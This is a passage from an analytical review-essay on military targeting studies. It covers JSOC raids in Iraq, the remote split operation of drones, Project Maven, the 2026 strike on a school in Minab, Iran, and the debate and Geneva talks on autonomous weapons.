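The larger campaign has a much better reputation. Lindsay reports an estimate that JSOC removed as many as 12,000 alleged insurgents between 2003 and 2008, killing perhaps a third of them, and says that many writers credit the campaign with crippling the Sunni insurgency. Others point out that Sunnis and Shias had by then separated into different areas and so had fewer occasions to fight, or give the credit to the Anbar tribes and to local vigilantes who killed Al-Qaeda members. All these things happened within a few years of one another, so no one can tell from a fall in violence across Iraq which of them caused it.

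Lindsay allows that raids like JSOC's may have helped before mid-2007. He suspects that his own unit's raids had little effect on Al-Qaeda in Iraq, mainly because the top targets on its list at the start of the deployment were still on it at the end. That is a telling failure by the unit's own standard, but capturing 300 lesser figures may still have achieved something, and a useful effect would have been hard to detect in a province that was already fairly quiet. The praise for JSOC does not refute his view, since JSOC had far greater resources.

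He ran the non-lethal work in an organisation that looked down on it, and he says so himself. The position let him notice what the SEALs ignored, but it also gave him a reason to think the ignored work was the important part. His evidence about the unit's files is more reliable than his evidence about Anbar, because a SEAL who loved raids could have counted the duplicate files and got the same number.

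Lindsay retold the Anbar story in a 2020 book, which other scholars have reviewed. Grauer, Biddle and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-9*, praise the book highly. Stephen Biddle, who had worked in several headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan, writes that everything about the task force rang true. His support is useful because he did not share Lindsay's post, but he was recognising a type of organisation and had not checked this one. He also found the link between the book's cases and military power unclear. Grossman, in *Book Review*, introduces a second set of reviews, in which Derek Reveron asks for a comparison with conventional forces in the same place and time. The Marines would have been the obvious choice. If they had equally messy data and still came to understand local politics, the SEALs' preferences would explain more than the friction does.

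The editors describe Lindsay's colleagues more harshly than he does, writing of a world in which "a preference for violence trumps a commitment to non-violent engagement". Lindsay does describe such a preference, but he also says that the staff earnestly wanted to win the war and that some insurgents were still terrorising people. He objects that the unit resorted to raids automatically when it had other options.

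### Two crews for one flight

Lindsay thinks that drone strikes may be easier to supervise than raids like these, because nearly everyone involved works at a distance and has to leave digital records. The issue's last article looks at how this remote work is organised. Elish's doctoral dissertation, *24/7* (2018), which presents the same study at greater length, describes what the Air Force calls remote split operations. A crew near the war launches and lands the drone, and a crew elsewhere, usually in the United States, flies the mission in between.

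The launch crew controls the aircraft through a direct radio link. It flies the aircraft to a set altitude, checks its systems and contacts the distant crew by text chat or telephone. Control then passes to a satellite link. The signal runs from the drone to a leased commercial satellite, down to a US base in Europe, and through undersea cables to a ground control station at a base such as Creech in Nevada. The launch crew takes over again for landing.

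The Air Force needs the nearby crew because of the signal delay. A signal takes about a second and a half to travel one way, so a pilot in Nevada sees the aircraft as it was a second and a half ago, and the pilot's correction takes another second and a half to arrive. The total delay of about three seconds matters a great deal when a drone is about to land, though little when it is circling at altitude. The satellite link also drops out fairly often.

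Elish's main staffing example concerns the Predator and the Reaper, the Air Force's two armed drones at the time. According to a 2014 source she cites, a standard 24-hour operation required four aircraft and 210 people, 61 of them near the war and 149 in the United States. Only 14 of the 210, or one in fifteen, were pilots. Another 14 were sensor operators, who aim the cameras and the targeting laser, and 56 were intelligence analysts, four for every pilot. The remaining 126 included maintenance and communications staff and an unspecified number of legal analysts.

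These figures are more than a decade old and leave out the factory workers and programmers, but they show that "unmanned" was a poor description of the system at the time. Determining whether drones need more people than ordinary aircraft would require a count for a crewed plane flying the same hours. Elish gives better evidence that the system was limited by people. In 2015, the Air Force cut its planned number of drone flights because it had too few trained pilots.

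### How the work came to be split

Elish argues that nothing about the aircraft made this arrangement inevitable. The Predator first flew in the Balkans in 1995, with its crew at a base in the region, and remote split operations began only in 2001. Canada did not use them, and Britain started only around 2012. This is good evidence that an air force could do without them, although Britain's later change suggests that they also had practical attractions.

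She traces the idea back to the Vietnam War. From 1967 to 1972 the US military dropped thousands of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route through Laos, to detect movement, sound and smell. Aircraft relayed the signals to computers at a base in Thailand, where analysts worked out coordinates for bomber pilots who probably saw only jungle. The North Vietnamese drove cattle past the sensors and hung up bags of animal urine to cause false readings, but the base kept producing statistics of success. The programme cost at least 6 billion dollars. The veteran Eric Herter told a public meeting in 1971 that in this kind of war "no man plays a single decisive part".

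The Gulf War of 1991 gave the Pentagon a reputation for precision. Texas Instruments, which made a guidance system for laser-guided bombs, advertised "One target, one bomb". The US government's auditors later concluded that the military and the manufacturers had made many overstated, misleading or unverifiable claims. In the Balkans, after the Gulf War, the Predator drone sent video back to the Pentagon, and generals far from the fighting began to feel that they could see it for themselves. General Wesley Clark reportedly rang a commander to ask when he would deal with two Serb tanks at the end of a bridge.

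The last step, flying the drone from the United States, had a legal cause. In 2000 the CIA was using the Predator to look for Osama bin Laden, with Air Force officers flying it from Ramstein in Germany. When the CIA wanted to arm it, officials worried about the legal and diplomatic trouble if a US officer fired a missile from German soil in a secret operation. They considered having a CIA employee fire the missile, an idea that became known as the "monkey switch". Engineers instead found a way to fly the aircraft from the United States, and in September 2001, days after the attacks on New York and Washington, a crew did so from a trailer at CIA headquarters.

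Elish takes much of this from journalists, especially Richard Whittle. The story of Ramstein supports her argument well, since it concerns a legal question unrelated to the quality of the aircraft. The Vietnam link is weaker. The sensor network and the drone both separate the person who detects from the person who attacks, but this doesn't show that the Predator's engineers had Vietnam in mind. Her interviews help a little. An Air Force major told her that when the early Predator pilots looked for an identity, they felt closer to the gunships and low-flying observation planes of Vietnam than to earlier drones. But this is evidence of how pilots wanted to see themselves after the system already existed.

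### What the interviews could not reach

Elish did fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 at six locations in the United States. She talked to serving and retired officers, contractors and engineers, went to trade fairs, and visited ground control stations used for training. One pilot told her that the station looked "like someone just kept adding another screen". People in the field also told her that contractors often launched the drones and almost always maintained them, and she backed this up with published contracts. Official diagrams of the system show neither fact.

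But she never saw a live mission, and a plan for joint research with the Air Force fell through. She studied only the Air Force, so her interviews offer little evidence about the CIA's strikes in Pakistan, the editors' main example of targeted killing. To protect her sources, she changed the names of bases and merged several people into one character, so readers cannot tell how many people held a view. Lindsay's account is also hard to check, because the records that would confirm it are classified. The military reviewed his article and found no secrets to remove, but this does not show that he was right.

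Interviewees may also have reasons to keep quiet. Elish began her research because of news reports that drone pilots were suffering from post-traumatic stress. The officers she met hardly mentioned it, and when it came up they said the press had misunderstood. She notes that pilots who admit to such stress face stigma and can lose their duties, so the officers' silence is weak evidence that the problem was rare.

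Her contacts also could not legally tell her much about how a crew decides to fire, so she turned to an official investigation, as Wilke had. It examined a 2010 strike in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, that killed dozens of civilians whom a Predator crew had been watching. The inquiry left the sort of record that Lindsay hopes will make drone strikes easier to supervise, but it took place only after the civilians had been killed. When asked what others could learn from the incident, one officer answered, "Not to trust birds", meaning the drone overhead. He said that his community had grown up believing it could rely on them.

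## What the studies imply for the debate on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. People run every system studied in the special issue, so none is an autonomous weapon, and the introduction mentions automation only in passing. The issue still matters to this debate because critics and defenders of autonomous weapons both base arguments on the mistakes people make in targeting.

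Critics of autonomous weapons can draw four arguments from the special issue, about recognition, labour, time and human control. Elish makes the argument about labour, and the editors discuss time in one sentence. The arguments about recognition and human control are inferences from the Kunduz strike, though Suchman later made the one about recognition herself.

### Recognition and labour

Image-recognition software usually learns from examples that people have labelled. Suppose a contractor had built a training set from the infrared video of Kunduz. The German officers would have labelled every dot near the tankers as hostile, while the American pilots would have labelled many of the same dots as unknown. Software trained on either set of labels would reproduce the judgement of the people who made them, and a high score for matching the labels would not show that they were right.

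This difficulty is real but limited. Trainers could base their labels on the school registers and voter cards that investigators later found, which are better evidence than officers had on the night. A worse obstacle is that the video showed only warm shapes, so even perfect labels might have taught the software nothing useful. The argument also hardly applies to a weapon that attacks only military radar stations, since people seldom disagree about what those are.

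According to the argument about labour, calling a system autonomous hides who is responsible for it, because people still build, maintain and authorise it. Elish writes that new technologies "obscure the ways in which human labor and social relations are reconfigured". A weapon that picked its own targets would still need engineers to set the level of certainty required before it fires, staff to load its maps and a commander to switch it on.

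The excuse that the machine did it therefore fails, but autonomy can still make a difference. A drone's sensor operator sees the man on the screen, while a programmer who set a threshold two years earlier doesn't know he exists. Spreading responsibility over more people can also make it harder to hold any one of them to account. Elish's staffing figures describe drones with crews, so they don't show how many people an autonomous weapon would need.

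### Time and human control

Suchman and colleagues write that the shrinking time frames of automated warfare "further close down the space for deliberation or questioning". They offer no measurements, and the issue's own cases suggest that speed is only part of the problem. At Kunduz the jets were overhead for more than half an hour, long enough for the pilots to question the order repeatedly. In Anbar, the raiding teams cut headquarters' review short by sending in their plans late. Software could give reviewers back some time by doing routine checks for them, but commanders may prefer to use that time for more strikes.

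Several people were in the chain of decisions at Kunduz. The pilots doubted the order but still bombed, partly because they depended on the ground controller for information they could not check. Keeping a person in the chain, a common reassurance about military AI, may therefore not prevent a strike even when that person has doubts.

The presence of a person is therefore not enough. But Kunduz is a poor argument for removing the person. The pilots proposed flying low over the sandbank, which might have cleared people from it, while an automated system working from the Germans' labels would have had no basis for proposing an alternative. The pilots lacked information of their own and a readiness to refuse, and a rule that merely requires "a human in the loop" guarantees neither.

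### When the law helps to justify killing

All four arguments rest on the principle of distinction, that armies should attack only fighters, and concern problems with how armies apply it. Perugini and Gordon find a problem in the principle itself, because an army can stretch its categories to justify killing non-combatants. They describe an "apparatus of distinction" through which an army gathers intelligence, directs the violence during the fighting, and interprets that violence so that it can claim to have obeyed the law.

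The introduction does not apply its argument to autonomous weapons, but the argument implies that a machine that followed the law flawlessly would not solve the problem. An army could widen the category of people it may attack, and the machine would apply the wider category just as flawlessly. The machine's records would then help the army defend each killing.

The claim goes too far if it means that the principle of distinction does nothing else. Without the principle, an army would not need to call anyone a human shield before bombing him, and his family would have no such rule to accuse the army of breaking. Perugini and Gordon are more convincing about who controls the categories than about whether civilians would be better off without those categories.

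### From kill lists to Project Maven

In 2016 Jutta Weber, one of the editors, published "Keep adding", an article on kill lists, drone warfare and the politics of databases. The special issue's introduction cites it on profiling and describes the data mining involved as driven by "possibilistic logics and iterative tinkering", meaning that analysts look for anyone who might be a threat and keep adjusting the search. A list made this way grows easily, because one suspicious contact can add a name, while removing it requires somebody to show that the person is harmless.

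Suchman extended the argument to AI in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, which appeared in a 2020 journal issue on technology and security. The paper examines Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense announced in April 2017. Drones were producing more video than analysts could watch, and the project was meant to train software to detect and classify objects in the footage. People labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories that the department did not publish. After its employees protested, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for the project.

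Suchman's main point is that talk of "accuracy" confuses whether a weapon hits the point its crew have chosen with whether they have chosen the right person. Engineers can improve the first for decades without improving the second. She borrows a related distinction from the 1980s dispute over American missile defence, when critics separated checking that a system meets its specification from checking that the specification fits the world. Her example is the phrase "ISIS pickup truck", taken from the press coverage. Software can learn to recognise a pickup by its shape, but it can't recognise membership of Islamic State that way.

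She also shows how analysts made the problem look solvable. In a presentation on intelligence methods, an executive at the arms company Northrop Grumman wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Once analysts define an enemy by a pattern of movement, software that tracks movement can appear to find enemies.

Suchman's figures come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of US strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, 52 were known high-value targets, 534 were civilians and another 190 were children. The remaining 2,565, more than three quarters, are listed only as "other". This is good evidence that outsiders could not say who most of the dead were, but not that all of them were innocent. Every one of these strikes also came before Project Maven, so the errors in them were human. Suchman nevertheless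 concludes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" the harm. Her evidence supports the weaker conclusion that software built on the same categories would have the same faults.

### The case for the machine

Defenders of autonomous weapons can read the special issue as a list of human failures, including the impatience of the helicopter crew in Baghdad, the siege mentality at Kunduz and the SEALs' preference for raids.

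The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for many years that machines might do better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, he argues, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain. Fear and anger do not affect its decisions, and it can combine information from more sources than a soldier can in the same time. Arkin does not claim that such a machine would be perfect. He compares it with how soldiers actually behave in war, and the special issue shows how badly they can behave.

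Suchman accepts that soldiers misread situations and that others cite their mistakes as a reason to automate. But she argues that the situations themselves are too uncertain for anyone to specify in an algorithm. She also quotes Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company, who approved of Project Maven but pointed out that terrorism is rare, so software has few examples to learn from.

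She asserts the impossibility more than she demonstrates it, but some of the issue's cases do count against Arkin. A machine given the military lawyer's 2007 ruling that nobody can surrender to an aircraft would also have killed the two men who were trying to surrender. Removing fear and anger helps when they caused the mistake, but it doesn't correct a bad rule or an informant's false report, and such a report mattered a great deal at Kunduz.

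### Minab, 28 February 2026

The American and Israeli war on Iran has tested these arguments on a much larger scale. US forces used the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, where 156 civilians died, 120 of them children.

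Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, suggests targets and helps staff match weapons to them. It is not an autonomous weapon, because people decide what to strike. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the school, so the public account depends on current and former officials who have talked to reporters.

The school stood on what had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Yet the building was still coded as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed it to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. American analysts had noticed the changes in 2019, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026),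 a Chinese summary of US press reports, but they had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

Lindsay's unit in Anbar also lost information between systems, and in both cases the operation continued despite the friction.

Defenders of automation can also use Minab as evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts behind the target lists. By his account, AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike and sent anything odd for computer analysis. Nobody has established whether they requested that analysis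 in this case.

The later reports complicate his headline. According to 凤凰网, some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and officials counted over-reliance on the software among the causes. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Both accounts can be true, because analysts left the mistake in the data and some of the people who might have caught it thought the software would.

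Of the four arguments, the one about labour is the best supported. A single strike involved image analysts, the agency that coded the target, reviewers at Central Command and a software company, and the company has already said which parts of the work were not its responsibility. The strike also supports the argument about human control, since people were in charge of every stage and none of them stopped it.

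Recognition explains the strike less well, at least in the form that Kunduz suggests. Nobody in these accounts regarded the pupils as legitimate targets, and military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken the building off the list had they known it was a school. The elastic legal categories that Perugini and Gordon describe do not explain the strike either. Suchman's distinction fits, because greater precision could not have saved the children once planners had chosen the building.

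The evidence on the role of time pressure is mixed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. On the first day in Iran, strikes hit a new target about every minute and a half on average. But the base at Minab had probably been on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and the crucial note had been in the wrong system for seven years. Haste did not create the error, though the number of targets may have made it harder to find.

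Iran also shows that target lists do not always grow. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. A list of buildings and bases in a war between states can run out, but a list of suspicious people may not.

### What evidence would decide

Researchers could test Arkin's claim directly by giving trained crews and software the same recordings of past operations in which later investigation had established who was there. They would then count the civilians each would have attacked and the real threats each would have missed. Some recordings would have to come from places new to the software. General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, acknowledged that its programs, trained on video from the Middle East, needed more work when conditions in the trial area differed.

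Even if the software clearly outperformed people, total harm could still rise. If it halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong people, and the army then struck three times as often, the number of wrongful strikes would rise by half. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have fewer fatal accidents on balance than human drivers. The comparison fails here, as he partly concedes, because automation also lets an army carry out more strikes and could produce deadly errors on a large scale.

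Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and he said that AI that merely copies current practice will make the same mistakes faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

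Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Verifying intelligence is the use of software that Minab most clearly shows the need for. Outsiders can judge these checks only if the military publishes which errors they catch and miss.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement. Before the review conference that opened on 16 November, an Irish-led coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous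 Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the coalition wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. The United States largely preferred to let each state set its own controls in line with existing law.

The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night. Russia objected, and by half past three both that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone. Løvold, writing in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, thinks states will now have to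 seek one elsewhere. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

A treaty limited to weapons that act without human involvement would not have covered the strike on Minab, where people approved the target. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots already refers to "AI in the targeting cycle" as well as autonomous weapons. Negotiators who adopted that wider scope would have to specify what a human reviewer must know, how long the review must last and who is responsible for the data, all of which would have mattered at Minab.
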